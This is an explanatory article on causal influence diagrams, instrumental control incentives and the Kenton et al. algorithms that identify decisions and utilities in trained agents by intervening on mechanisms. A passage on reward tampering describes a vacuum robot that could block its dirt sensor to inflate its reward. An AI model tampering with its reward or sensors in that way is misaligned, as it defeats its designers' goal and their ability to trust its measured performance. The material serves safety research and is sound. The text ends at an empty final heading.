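# How Utility Variables Are Identified in Causal Models of Trained AI Agents

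## Causal diagrams of decisions and what a utility node means

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what a decision-maker can observe, what it can choose, what its choices affect, and its utility, which is the quantity it tries to increase. AI safety researchers draw these diagrams for trained AI systems because a correct diagram lets them work out in advance which parts of the world a system would gain by influencing, such as a user's opinions or the sensor that determines its score. Those conclusions depend on which variable is labeled as the utility. One can usually ask a person what they are trying to increase, but for a trained neural network there are several plausible answers, and they lead to different predictions.

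### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow to each variable from its direct causes, which are called its parents. The arrows never form a cycle. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Causality*, give the example of a garden, with a single arrow from the sprinkler to the grass. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green when the sprinkler is on, and turns green 30% of the time when it is off.

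It follows that the grass is green 51% of the time, and that the sprinkler is on in about 59% of those cases. Someone who sees green grass should therefore raise their estimate that the sprinkler is on from 30% to 59%, but someone who lays green turf should leave it at 30%. Laying turf is an intervention, written $do(G=\text{green})$, which means it replaces the process that normally sets one variable and leaves every other process alone. Switching the sprinkler on by hand is also an intervention, but it does change the grass, because the arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass. A table of how often each combination occurs does not show the arrow's direction.

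A structural causal model is a causal graph with equations behind the arrows. All the chance sits in background variables, such as the weather, and every other variable is a definite function of its parents $\mathrm{Pa}_V$ and its own background variable $\varepsilon_V$:

$$V = f_V(\mathrm{Pa}_V, \varepsilon_V)$$

The intervention $do(X=x)$ replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$. A soft intervention replaces it with another equation, as when the gardener puts the sprinkler on a timer. We can also change one equation while keeping the background fixed to work out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Today the sprinkler is on and the grass is green. Since the sprinkler is on, it is not raining, so the grass would not have been green with the sprinkler off.

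### Decisions, utilities and chance variables

A causal influence diagram sorts the variables of a causal graph into three types. A decision node (a rectangle, by convention) has no equation until a decision-maker supplies one. A utility node (a diamond) is a number whose expected value the decision-maker tries to make large. Every other variable is a chance node. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines utility nodes as having no outgoing arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) had allowed outgoing arrows because forbidding them makes some problems with several time steps awkward to draw.

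For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might look after two rooms, one of which is dirty. The state $S$ is the position of the dirty room, left or right with equal probability. The robot observes $S$ and takes an action $A$, driving either left or right. The next state $S'$ is the condition of the floor afterwards, and the reward $R$ is 1 if both rooms are clean and 0 otherwise. The arrows are $S \to A$, $S \to S'$, $A \to S'$ and $S' \to R$. $A$ is the decision node, $R$ is the utility node, and $S$ and $S'$ are chance nodes.

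A policy is the rule that fills in the decision. For the robot it is a set of probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, the chance of taking action $a$ on seeing state $s$. Once there is a policy, the model gives an expected utility:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, R(s')$$

When a diagram has several utility nodes, $V(\pi)$ is the expectation of their sum. An optimal policy is one that maximizes $V(\pi)$. Suppose the robot cleans a dirty room nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the floor as it was. Then driving to the dirty room earns 0.9 on average, while always driving left earns 0.45. Drawing $R$ as a diamond amounts to predicting that the robot will drive to the dirty room.

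*Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, when they replaced unwieldy decision trees in decision analysis. The main aim in that field was to help people make better decisions, as *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) recounts. An analyst who advises a company can get the utility from the client. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) instead used the diagrams to predict what machine learning systems will do after training on an objective.

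An adviser takes the utility node as an input, but for someone predicting a trained system, it is a hypothesis about that system and can be false. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that modellers often assume their causal model without much justification. They propose an experimental test, which changes how a variable comes about and checks whether the policy adapts.

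### The instrumental control incentive

Given a utility node, we can ask which variables a good policy influences to gain utility. The robot gets its reward through its effect on the floor. It may also wear out the carpet, but it gains nothing from that. *Agent Incentives* describes the first kind of influence using the term "instrumental control incentive", which exists when an optimal decision gains utility by influencing some variable $X$.

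The formal definition uses a what-if question like the one about the garden. Let $X_d$ be the value $X$ would have had if the decision had been $d$. Let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the total utility when the system decides as it actually does, except that $X$ takes the value $X_d$. In a situation where the decision-maker has observed $\mathrm{pa}_D$, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

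$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

for some alternative decision $d$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a friendlier way to think about it. Imagine two copies of the decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts through every other route. If the copy that works through $X$ makes a difference to utility, $X$ has the incentive.

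Suppose the left room is dirty. The robot's optimal action is to drive left, which earns 0.9 on average. If the robot drives left but the floor is given the condition it would have had if the robot had driven right, the left room is still dirty and the reward is 0. Because the two rewards differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on $S'$. There is none on $S$, because the robot can't change which room was dirty to begin with. There is also none on carpet wear, even if every optimal policy causes it, because changing the amount of wear doesn't change the reward.

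One rarely needs to do this calculation. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node. $X$ may be the utility node itself, if the decision can affect it. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one choice of equations for the graph produces it, but the real system may have different equations. Without such a path, no choice of equations can produce the incentive. For example, an arrow from $S'$ to $R$ permits the reward to depend on the floor, but a broken reward program that always outputs 1 is consistent with the same arrow. This is why *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent. The graph also doesn't show how strong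 an incentive is.

### Moving the label

The path test takes the position of the diamond as given, and a one-step problem shows how much the result depends on that position. Many systems choose actions using a learned table or network $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the expected reward of action $a$ in state $s$. When the left room is dirty, a good estimate for the robot is 0.9 for driving left and 0 for driving right. The robot looks up both numbers and takes the action with the higher one.

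Carey draws two diagrams of such a system. In one, the utility is the reward $R$. The path $A \to S' \to R$ runs through the next state, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $S'$. In the other, the utility is the estimate $\hat{R} = Q(S, A)$, whose only parents are the state and the action. The action still affects the floor, and the floor still affects $R$, but neither the floor nor $R$ lies on a path from the action to $\hat{R}$. The robot therefore has no incentive to influence the floor or the reward under the path test, and the cleaning is a side effect of choosing actions with high Q-values.

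Relabelling the diagram doesn't make the system any safer, though, because it is still the same robot cleaning the same rooms. Carey, who credits the example to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, points out that any harmful influence on the next state could still be finely tuned to the system's objective. The version with $\hat{R}$ treats $Q$ as a fixed fact about the world, so it leaves out that the numbers in $Q$ were fitted to rewards that depended on the floor. If driving left had started to make the left room dirtier, retraining would have produced different numbers and a different choice.

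### What training does

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. When the network controls actions, its policy is the rule that maps its inputs to actions. For a robot, the input might be a camera image and the output a pair of probabilities. For a chatbot, the input is the text so far and the output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. Different weights give a different policy, so we choose a policy by choosing weights.

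Training does this by small corrections. The engineers write down a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on a batch of data. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

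where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Then it repeats with new data, often many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure requires the network to contain any representation of the loss. The update changes the weights from outside.

In the simplest case, the loss measures the gap between the network's answer and a known correct one. Reinforcement learning has no list of correct answers. The system acts, and a program or a person scores what happened; this score is the reward. An episode is usually a chain of one-step problems, each starting from the state the previous step led to, and what matters is the expected sum of the rewards. Training then has to make actions that led to high reward more probable. Policy gradient methods, one common family, do this by building a loss from the rewards so that taking a step to reduce the loss raises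 expected reward on average.

The reward is a score for behaviour, while the loss is the quantity that gradient descent minimises, and it often contains more than the reward. Engineers may add a penalty for straying too far from an earlier version of the network or a bonus for trying varied actions, and they may rescale the rewards within each batch.

### Four candidates

A person who speaks of "the utility" of a trained system may mean any of these:

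1. The designers' goal, which is what the people who built the system want it to achieve.
2. The computed reward, the number that the reward process outputs during training.
3. The full training objective, meaning everything whose gradient the weights follow, including penalties and rescaling.
4. Whatever the finished network pursues once its weights no longer change, if it pursues anything.

The choice of utility node hardly matters if all the candidates recommend the same behaviour, but they can easily recommend different behaviour. Suppose the robot's reward program has no direct measurement of the floor and relies on a dirt sensor $O$. The reward now depends on the floor only through the sensor, $S' \to O \to R$, and there is an extra arrow $A \to O$ because the robot can park with the sensor against a wall. If the utility is the designers' goal, a clean floor, then the sensor is on no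 path to it and the robot has no incentive to interfere with the reading. If the utility is $R$, the robot can influence it through the path $A \to O \to R$. In *Reward Tampering*, Everitt and colleagues distinguish intended rewards, which encourage the task the designers have in mind, from observed rewards, which the system receives. They also describe two types of tampering, one that influences the reward function itself and one that influences the information that reaches it. Blocking the sensor is an example of the second type.

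The training objective can differ from the reward even when the reward is flawless. Suppose engineers start with a robot that nearly always drives left, and subtract a penalty for departing from that behaviour to keep training stable. If the penalty is heavy, the policy that maximises the full objective will still sometimes drive left when the dirt is on the right. That policy looks like a poor optimiser if we measure only reward, but it is optimal for the objective used in training.

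A utility node is harder to identify for a trained network, because two networks can earn identical rewards throughout training while pursuing different goals. If the dirty room always had its light on during training, a network that drives towards light scores as well as one that drives towards dirt. The two behave differently only later, when someone leaves a light on in a clean room. In *Reward Tampering*, Everitt and colleagues analyse the objective of the training process and deliberately set aside the possibility that the learned model is an optimiser with an objective of its own.

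Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The training process meets this definition because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The frozen policy generally does not, since its weights stay the same however the environment changes. By this definition, the trained network may well have no utility node, even if its behavior looks purposeful.

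## Testing for a utility node by changing mechanisms

A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent in the sense of Kenton and colleagues, because its choice of price depends on what the price will bring about. If the firm learns that customers have become more sensitive to price, it will choose a different one. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also has an effect, but it is not an agent, because it won't grow if someone fits a wider pipe.

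We can look for utilities by changing how an outcome comes about and checking whether a policy changes in response. If it does, someone or something chose that policy partly for its effect on the outcome, or on something further downstream. A second experiment can show which. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that takes a set of unlabelled variables and returns a causal influence diagram.

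### Mechanism variables

In an ordinary causal graph of the garden, the sprinkler and the grass each have a node, but the rule by which water turns the grass green is part of an equation. A mechanised causal model gives every such rule its own node. Each ordinary variable $V$, now called an object-level variable, gets one extra parent $\tilde V$, its mechanism variable, whose value determines how $V$ depends on its object-level parents. The mechanism of a chance variable is a table of probabilities, and the mechanism of a decision is the policy.

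Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed these models for games between several decision-makers. Kenton and colleagues use a version without labels for decisions and utilities, because they want to find those labels.

These models allow arrows between mechanisms, whereas causal modelling usually assumes that mechanisms don't affect each other. For example, air gets colder with altitude in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Policies are an exception. In a 2023 essay on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones, who waters a lawn to keep it green. If someone replaces the grass with a type that needs less water, Mr Jones may well water less. The model therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of the grass to the watering policy, although the ordinary arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass.

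We can intervene in two ways. A mechanism intervention changes $\tilde V$, and the decision-maker can adapt to it. An object-level intervention sets $V$ itself after all the policies are in place, so no policy adapts to it. Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions, and their job market example shows how different the results can be.

In the example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A hard worker loses 1 by going to university, a lazy worker loses 2, and either gains 5 from a job. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one, but its hiring program can only use whether the worker has a degree. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, and the program hires everyone without a degree and rejects anyone who has one. If we force a worker to go to university without the firm's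 knowledge, the program rejects them and they end up with $-1.5$ on average. If the firm knows in advance that every worker will be sent, its best program hires graduates, and the worker gets $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$ on average. The worker goes to university in both cases, but the firm can adapt its program only in the second. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) also covers the cases in between, where each agent sees some interventions and misses others.

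Repetition helps explain how a policy can respond to the mechanism of an outcome that comes after the decision. Suppose an algorithm repeatedly picks a slot machine and receives a payout. If we draw two rounds separately, the payout rule affects the payout in round one, which affects the policy in round two, and every arrow points forward in time. Kenton and colleagues then remove the first round's choice and payout from the graph and merge the two copies of each mechanism, which leaves a single arrow from the payout rule to the policy. On this reading, a mechanism intervention is a change that holds in every round, and we measure the response after learning has settled. An object-level intervention is a change in a single round after learning has settled.

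In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey objected that physical systems don't come with their variables sorted into mechanisms and object-level variables, so it is unclear whether a spinal reflex, for example, counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a repeated game provides a natural way to sort them. He attributed the reflex to a decision by evolution, which would have given humans a different reflex in a different environment. Whether the reflex counts as a policy therefore depends on which process of adaptation one considers. Although the sorting is much harder for an ant, it is fairly easy for a system trained over many episodes, because we can treat what happens within an episode as object-level and the rules that hold across episodes as mechanisms.

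### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$). This choice affects its position ($X$), which affects whether it gets the cheese ($U = 1$ if it does, $U = 0$ if not). The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse can't see the cheese before choosing.

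If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese when it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or when it slips and the cheese is on the left.

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (1-p)q + p(1-q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30$$

A mouse that wants cheese should go right. The mechanism $\tilde X$ is how slippery the ice is (described by $p$), $\tilde U$ is where the cheese is usually placed (described by $q$), and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy.

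Now suppose we make a mechanism intervention by changing $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1, and run the experiment until the mouse has learned about the change. Going right now yields cheese with probability 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70, so the mouse's policy switches from right to left. If we instead wait until the mouse has settled on going right and then put the cheese on the left once, the mouse still goes right and gets the cheese only if it slips, which happens a quarter of the time.

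The advantage of going right over going left simplifies to

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

which is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ with the original numbers. The best choice flips whenever $p$ or $q$ crosses one half, and if either of them is exactly one half, the choice makes no difference.

### Algorithm 1: finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 first has to find out which variables directly affect which others. Its input is interventional data, meaning a record of how the variables behave when an experimenter sets some of them. It treats object-level variables and mechanisms alike, and it goes through every ordered pair of variables $W$ and $V$:

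1. Fix every variable except $W$ and $V$ by intervention.
2. Set $W$ to one value, then to another, and compare the distribution of $V$ in the two cases.
3. Draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$ if the distributions differ for at least one choice of the fixed values and of the two values of $W$.

Fixing the other variables separates direct effects from indirect ones. Switching from left to right changes the mouse's chance of getting cheese, but only by changing its position $X$. If we hold $X$ fixed, say by placing the mouse in the right-hand square whatever it chose, its choice $D$ no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The algorithm therefore draws $D \to X$ and $X \to U$, but no arrow from $D$ to $U$.

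The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, and so thirty ordered pairs. The procedure finds seven arrows. Two are between object-level variables, $D \to X$ and $X \to U$. Three go from a mechanism to its own variable. The last two, $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, point to the policy, $\tilde D$, because the mouse changes its behaviour when we change either the ice or the placement of the cheese. The procedure also checks that the result has the form of a mechanised model, with exactly one mechanism for each object-level variable, and reports an error if it doesn't.

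In the forum discussion, Zachary Kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he hadn't considered this in much detail. The number of pairs does grow at that rate, but the procedure may also have to try every combination of values for the variables it holds fixed, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods that require more assumptions, and Kenton suggested merging variables when the procedure would take too long.

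### Algorithm 1: which arrows are terminal

Both the ice and the placement of the cheese affect the mouse's policy, but the mouse wants only the cheese for its own sake. To tell these influences apart, the second half of Algorithm 1 cuts variables off from their effects and checks whether the policy still responds to changes in their mechanisms.

Cutting a variable off means making each of its children ignore it. Kenton and colleagues do this with what they call a structural mechanism intervention, which is a setting $\tilde v$ of the mechanism $\tilde V$ under which $V$ no longer depends on its object-level parents:

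$$\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}_V, do(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid do(\tilde V = \tilde v))$$

The cut has to be a mechanism intervention so that the decision-maker can adapt to it. If we secretly made the cheese independent of the mouse's position for one episode, the mouse would behave as before, and we would learn nothing about its reasons.

An arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ between two mechanisms is terminal if it passes two checks:

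1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after we cut $W$ off from its children.
2. $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ after we cut $V$ off from its children.

The first check tests whether $W$ matters apart from its effects. It passes if the response remains under at least one way of cutting $W$ off from those effects. The second check tests whether $\tilde V$ responds because of the effects of $V$, and it passes only if the response disappears under every way of cutting $V$ off from them.

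*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account for general readers, describes terminal arrows using only the first check. Replacing the mouse with a toy car on a wooden board shows why the second is needed. If a heavy cheese is usually placed on one side, the board warps over several months and the car rolls towards that side. The car's direction therefore responds to the usual placement of the cheese, and since $U$ has no children, the arrow passes the first check automatically. For the second check, we pick the car up after it sets off and put it down in a random square. Its direction now has no effect on whether it reaches the cheese, but it still rolls towards the side where the cheese usually is. Because the response persists when it should have disappeared, the arrow isn't terminal and the car's direction isn't a decision.

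For the mouse, we can do both checks with the formula for the advantage of going right, $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and they show that the arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ is terminal. In the first check, there is nothing to cut because $U$ has no children, and the policy still flips when $q$ goes from 0.9 to 0.1. In the second, we set $p = 0.5$ so that the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice. The advantage of going right is then $0 \times (2q - 1) = 0$ for every $q$, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves, and the response vanishes. We could also cut the connection between choice and position by always putting the mouse in the right-hand square. The response would vanish again, because the mouse would get cheese with probability $q$ whatever it chose.

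The arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ fails the first check. With the cheese in its usual place, the policy does respond to the ice. Lowering $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25 reverses the probabilities, so that going right yields cheese with probability $0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30$ and going left with probability 0.70. A mouse that usually slips should aim left in order to land on the right. But the first check requires us to cut position off from its child, $U$, which we do by setting $q = 0.5$, so that the mouse is equally likely to find cheese in either square. The advantage of going right is then $(2p-1) \times 0 = 0$ for every $p$, and the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice. This means that the mouse only cares about its position as a way of getting cheese.

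We can run the same experiment on the vacuum robot whose reward comes from a dirt sensor. Suppose we change how driving affects the floor, retrain the robot, and find that the policy changes. We would expect this whether the floor is the utility or matters only through the sensor. So we make the sensor give random readings and repeat the experiment. If retraining now produces the same policy however driving affects the floor, then the floor was instrumental, and the utility lies further along the path. We retrain the robot each time because a frozen policy generally can't adapt.

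### Algorithm 2 and the correctness theorem

Algorithm 2 turns the result into a causal influence diagram. For every terminal arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$, it labels $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. It labels all other variables chance variables, then drops the mechanisms and keeps the object-level arrows. The only terminal arrow in the mouse example is $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, so the algorithm labels $D$ a decision and $U$ a utility, leaves $X$ as a chance variable, and returns $D \to X \to U$. If there are several agents, it gives decisions and utilities the same colour if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities, and treats each colour as one agent. If no arrows connect the mechanisms, it returns an ordinary causal graph without any agents.

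Theorem 1 establishes that this works under certain conditions. Suppose that a system really does contain decisions and utilities, and that its true diagram is $\mathcal{G}_{\text{real}}$. Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{model}}$ be the diagram we get by applying Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2. Under five assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to every mechanism intervention,

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{model}} = \mathcal{G}_{\text{real}}$$

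For utilities, the proof has to show that the algorithms find every utility and that they don't label anything else as one.

To show that their method finds every utility $U$, Kenton and colleagues construct an experiment in which changing the mechanism of $U$ changes the agent's decision. Their assumptions guarantee that the agent has some decision $D$ with a directed path to $U$ that doesn't go through another of its utilities. They set the mechanisms so that each variable along this path copies the one before it and no other variable depends on $D$. Then $U$ equals $D$, so the agent chooses $D = 1$. When they invert the mechanism of $U$, so that $U$ is 1 if $D = 0$ and 0 if $D = 1$, the agent switches to $D = 0$. It would switch even if $U$ had no effect on anything else, because $U$ is valuable in itself. If $D$ is cut off from its children, every policy has the same expected utility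 and the agent has no reason to switch. The arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ therefore passes both checks.

We prove the other direction by contradiction. Suppose that $W$ isn't a utility but there is a terminal arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$. By assumption, only decisions have terminal arrows going into their mechanisms, so $V$ is a decision, and its policy only changes if the change in $\tilde W$ matters for the agent's expected utility. We have fixed every mechanism except $\tilde W$ and the policy, so $\tilde W$ can only affect utility through $W$. But $W$ isn't a utility, and it can't affect one because we have cut it off from its children. The policy therefore doesn't change, which contradicts the assumption that the arrow is terminal.

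In the mouse example, the first part means removing the ice and moving the cheese from always on the right to always on the left. The second part is the calculation with $q = 0.5$.

The theorem is about ideal agents. In their 2023 essay, MacDermott and colleagues say more cautiously that when one mechanism adapts to another, the first may belong to a decision and the second to a utility. They add that these criteria become necessary and sufficient if the agents are ideal game-theoretic players. A real mouse might take too long to notice that the cheese has moved, and a training run might stop before the policy has adapted. In either case, the experimenter would miss an arrow.

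### Algorithm 3: from a diagram to predictions

Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction, converting a labelled causal influence diagram into a mechanised graph. This is useful to someone who has drawn a diagram by guesswork, because the graph shows which changes the policy should and shouldn't respond to.

The algorithm gives every variable $V$ a mechanism $\tilde V$. For each decision $D$ and each other variable $V$, it then checks whether $\tilde V$ is relevant to the choice of policy at $D$, using a criterion from Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's earlier work on games. Roughly, $\tilde V$ is relevant if knowing it could change the agent's estimate of its own downstream utility, given what the agent observes and chooses. If $\tilde V$ is relevant, the algorithm draws an arrow $\tilde V \to \tilde D$. It makes the arrow terminal if $V$ is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path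 leads from $D$ to $V$ without passing through another of the agent's utilities.

In the simple version of the vacuum robot, the robot sees which room is dirty ($S$) before it chooses where to drive ($A$). Its best policy therefore doesn't depend on how often each room gets dirty, so there is no arrow from $\tilde S$ to $\tilde A$. The mechanisms of the floor's later condition ($\tilde S'$) and of the reward ($\tilde R$) both have arrows to $\tilde A$, but only the one from $\tilde R$ is terminal. An engineer could check that the arrow from $\tilde S$ is absent by making the left room get dirty more often and retraining the robot. If the robot then started driving to the clean room, either the diagram or the assumption that training finds the optimal policy would be wrong.

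Theorem 2 shows that, under the same assumptions, applying Algorithm 3 to a diagram and then Algorithm 2 to the result gives back the original diagram. Theorem 3 covers the opposite order and needs extra conditions, because a mechanised graph can contain information that a causal influence diagram cannot represent. For example, the mechanism of a chance variable may depend on another mechanism, and this dependence is lost when Algorithm 2 drops the mechanisms. Theorem 3 therefore only covers mechanised graphs that Algorithm 1 could have produced from a system that satisfies the assumptions, and in which every mechanism with incoming arrows from other mechanisms has at least one such arrow that is terminal.

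### Why watching isn't enough

Suppose we had only watched the mouse under the original conditions. It always goes right, it ends up in the right-hand square 75% of the time, and it gets the cheese 70% of the time. This is consistent with a mouse that wants cheese. But it is equally consistent with a mouse that likes the right-hand square and doesn't care about cheese, and with a wind-up toy that can only go right. No amount of further watching would separate them, because all three produce exactly the same data. Changing the mechanisms does separate them:

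| Usual conditions | Mouse that wants cheese | Mouse that wants the right-hand square | Wind-up toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.75$, $q = 0.9$ | right | right | right |
| $p = 0.75$, $q = 0.1$ | left | right | right |
| $p = 0.25$, $q = 0.9$ | left | left | right |
| $p = 0.25$, $q = 0.1$ | right | left | right |

The second mouse ignores the cheese but responds to the ice, and would still respond to the ice if its position had no effect on the cheese. The arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ is therefore terminal, and Algorithm 2 would label the mouse's position as the utility. The toy never responds, so it has no decision or utility.

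Some later work defines agents directly by tables like this one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls it robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every shift. This is a looser use of "agent", since even the toy has such a map, with the same policy in every row. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The first mouse couldn't have the right policy in every row without learning how its choices affect its position and how its position affects the cheese.

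Some measures do work from observed behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise the method of Kenton and colleagues because someone has to label the mechanisms by hand, and because it only gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is an agent. Their alternative takes a causal model and a candidate utility, and measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues that utility with some level of competence. In their example, a mouse can see where the cheese is. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

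This measure is a matter of degree, unlike the terminal arrows. But in the first row of the table, both mice and the toy score 0.69 for a utility that depends on getting cheese, because going right is the best way to get it. They also score 0.69 for a utility that depends on being in the right-hand square. A high score means that a utility predicts what the system did under the conditions we observed, and several utilities may do that equally well.

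Kenton and colleagues assume that experimental data are available and leave to future work the question of when observational data would be enough. They expect the method to be most practical in software simulations, where experiments take few resources, but they also suggest using it for thought experiments, in which a modeller reasons about how a policy would respond to a change without running anything. Everitt goes further in the forum discussion, saying that the main value of the work is conceptual clarification and that it is almost irrelevant whether practical causal inference algorithms exist.

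## What the test assumes and where it mislabels variables

The correctness proof by Kenton and colleagues rests on five assumptions. In plain words:

1. Draw a line from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. The lines join each agent's decisions and utilities into one cluster with at least one of each, and no two agents' clusters touch.
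2. After any mechanism intervention, every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, given the policies of the others.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several policies always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have terminal arrows pointing to their mechanisms. Nothing else adapts for the sake of its effects.
5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its parents in any way, and the agents can respond to the change.

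The clusters guarantee that some decision has a path to each utility. The proof requires this path to construct an experiment in which the policy responds. The clusters also let Algorithm 2 distinguish agents, because it groups everything connected by terminal arrows into one agent.

The test assumes that the agent is optimal, meaning it changes its policy whenever doing so would increase its expected utility. If a mouse kept going right out of habit, the algorithm would label the cheese a chance variable. Optimality also keeps the algorithm from mislabeling other variables as utilities, because an optimal agent adapts only to changes that affect its expected utility. This is a strong assumption for neural networks, since gradient training doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

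The fixed order for ties supports the check that cuts a decision off from its effects. When $p = 0.5$, the mouse gets the cheese half the time whatever it chooses. If it broke the tie by heading for the side where the cheese usually is, its policy would still respond to the cheese after the cut, and the algorithm would delete a correct arrow.

The assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows stops the algorithm from labelling ordinary variables as decisions. The proof relies on this assumption at this step and doesn't show that the two checks would catch every exception.

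The test can miss an agent whose policy responds only to changes larger than the experimenter can make. If a laboratory can vary $p$ and $q$ only between 0.6 and 0.9, the advantage of going right, $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, is always positive, so the mouse always goes right. The algorithm then finds no arrow into the mouse's policy and identifies no agent.

Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions, under which the algorithm finds every decision but may mislabel other variables as decisions. The model must include a utility or a variable on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make an intervention that changes the optimal policy and that the agent can respond to. They consider the cluster assumption the most restrictive of the five and give two examples of systems that violate it.

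### Two agents with the same utility

In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a person whose preferences it can't observe. Suppose the owner of the vacuum robot knows which room matters most today, and the robot has to infer this from what the owner does. Both get a utility of 1 if that room ends up clean. If we changed what counts as success, both would change their policies, so terminal arrows run from $\tilde U$ to the owner's decisions and to the robot's. Algorithm 2 therefore returns a diagram in which a single agent makes all these decisions.

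The algorithm has found the right decisions and the right utility, but it has merged two agents. The merged agent seems forgetful, because it knows which room matters when it makes the owner's decisions but not when it makes the robot's. Kenton and colleagues suggest a repair along these lines but leave it to future work. The robot's best policy depends on how the owner gives hints, and the owner's best policy depends on how the robot reads them. This kind of loop doesn't occur between the policies of a single agent with a good enough memory, so it could be a sign of two agents.

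### A utility that the decision doesn't affect

The other example has two agents, one of which can influence its own utility only through the other's expectations. Suppose a teacher decides each week how many stickers a page of homework earns ($A$). A pupil decides how many pages to do ($B$) before learning that week's rate. The pupil likes stickers and dislikes work, so their utility $U^B$ depends on both decisions. The teacher's utility $U^A$ depends only on the number of pages.

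Raising the rate this week has no effect on this week's homework, so the graph has no path from $A$ to $U^A$. But a teacher who is generous every week will get more homework, because the pupil learns what to expect. This influence runs through the policies, along the path $\tilde A \to \tilde B \to B \to U^A$.

The assumptions exclude this kind of strategy because each agent takes the other's policy as given. A teacher who reasons this way considers every rate equally good, and so always picks the first one in the fixed order, whatever homework is worth. The algorithms find the pupil's decision and utility, but they label $A$ and $U^A$ as chance variables, so the diagram doesn't show the teacher as an agent.

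The test would also miss a more far-sighted teacher. When Algorithm 1 tests a pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, including the pupil's policy, so the pupil can't respond and the teacher gains nothing by being generous. For the same reason, the test would also miss any system that pursues its goal only through its reputation.

### Leaving out the cheese

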